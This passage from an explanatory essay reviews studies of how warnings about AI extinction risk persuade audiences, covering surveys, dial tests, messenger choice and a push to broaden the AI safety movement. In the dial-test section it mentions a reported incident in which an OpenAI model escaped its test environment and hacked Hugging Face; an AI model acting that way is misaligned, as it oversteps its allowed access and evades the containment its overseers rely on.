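| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as we would expect if they had been missing steps in the argument. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few people to conclude much from. But before the talk, people who barely knew the argument gave estimates about as high as everyone else's, so they evidently hadn't needed those steps to believe the conclusion.

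The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. There was no comparison group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to agree with it. Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which could mean that they understood the matter better or just that Soares is persuasive.

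A small pilot by Wilson reports even larger effects from much less material. After about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of answers before and after, because participants judged their own change, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

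The Harvard results are consistent with the test of 18 messages, because a person could become more convinced that AI may kill everyone and still find a message about jobs a better reason to sign a petition.

### Changing the messenger

The research firm Engagious has come closest to testing who should deliver the warning. In dial tests, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, the first in late July 2026 and the second in August.

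The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers then no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

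This fits Alexander's idea that people wait for firmer evidence before they let a possible disaster change anything. It also suggests that some listeners discount a warning from someone who sells the product. But Engagious compared a warning with an event rather than comparing speakers, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants responded by naming films. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, and conservatives who distrust Altman may feel differently about a researcher at a charity.

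In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they were worried about a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". That is encouraging for advocates who want to start with familiar harms. But none of the six would achieve MIRI's goal of halting the development of superintelligence, so the objection that milder arguments win support only for milder policies still stands.

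An earlier experiment did vary the author. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gave AI experts randomly assigned warnings by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a technologist; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. But each wrote a different text, and Joy's was mainly about other technologies, so the experiment could not show whether the author's name mattered.

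Advocates already act as if the choice of messenger matters. In the comments on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader said the title made people want to check whether the authors were cranks, and that praise from well-known people who clearly aren't cranks was among the quickest ways to reassure them. Another thought the same praise would have impressed people less on a book with a timid title. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a permanent organisation, modelled on the British group Climate Outreach, to study audiences and train speakers they trust.

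None of these tests seems to have asked participants why they thought the speaker was giving the warning. The closest evidence is about why people reject the warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% of Americans in an earlier survey who disagreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Their most common objection, from 36% of them or about 9% of all respondents, was that other priorities mattered more, often climate change. People can object to the claim in this way without thinking the speaker is lying.

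### A movement of ordinary people

In March 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd and a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that April, the real crowd was between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, and their signs were more esoteric.

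One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". To get the joke, a passer-by had to know that GPUs are the chips companies use to train AI, and to recognise a line about a knife from the science fiction novel *Dune*. Another sign demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a reference to the OpenAI board's statement explaining why it had dismissed Altman in 2023. The protesters' main demand, that each company promise to pause if all the others did, was also hard to fit on a sign.

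Transformer argues that AI safety kept the public out on purpose. Its leaders thought a few clever people with access to companies and officials could solve the problem, and feared that publicity would start a race. That fear had some basis, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But their silence left the subject to lobbyists, populist politicians and angry individuals. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their field's mistakes, the main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Akshyae Singh, who helps people make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington respond to the movement with "Who are you guys?"

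The magazine's remedy is to take up the worries that people already have, about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, and to give up some control over the message. It sees these worries as connected to the researchers' own, because someone who loses a job to a machine and can do nothing about it has already lost some control to AI. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says that people who talk about such things may well "believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, too. (The headline's "normies" is itself insiders' slang for outsiders.)

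Transformer also suggests that the attack on Altman's house that April may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before a broad movement existed to channel people's anger. It notes that strangers on social media cheered the attack while AI safety insiders condemned it. The suggested explanation is speculative, since large movements have had violent members too, and a few gleeful Instagram comments are weak evidence of public opinion.

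A broader movement would be harder to portray as a closed subculture, but its new members would not add to the evidence that AI could cause extinction. Someone who marches to save her job shows that people fear for their jobs. She may also leave once she gets what she wants, such as a ban on a local data centre or money for retraining.

The advocates' dispute about honesty would come up at every meeting of such a movement. An AI safety researcher could march with the truck driver from Minnesota who worries about self-driving trucks, and she wouldn't be misleading him as long as she told him what she was afraid of. He might find her reason very strange but still be glad she was there.
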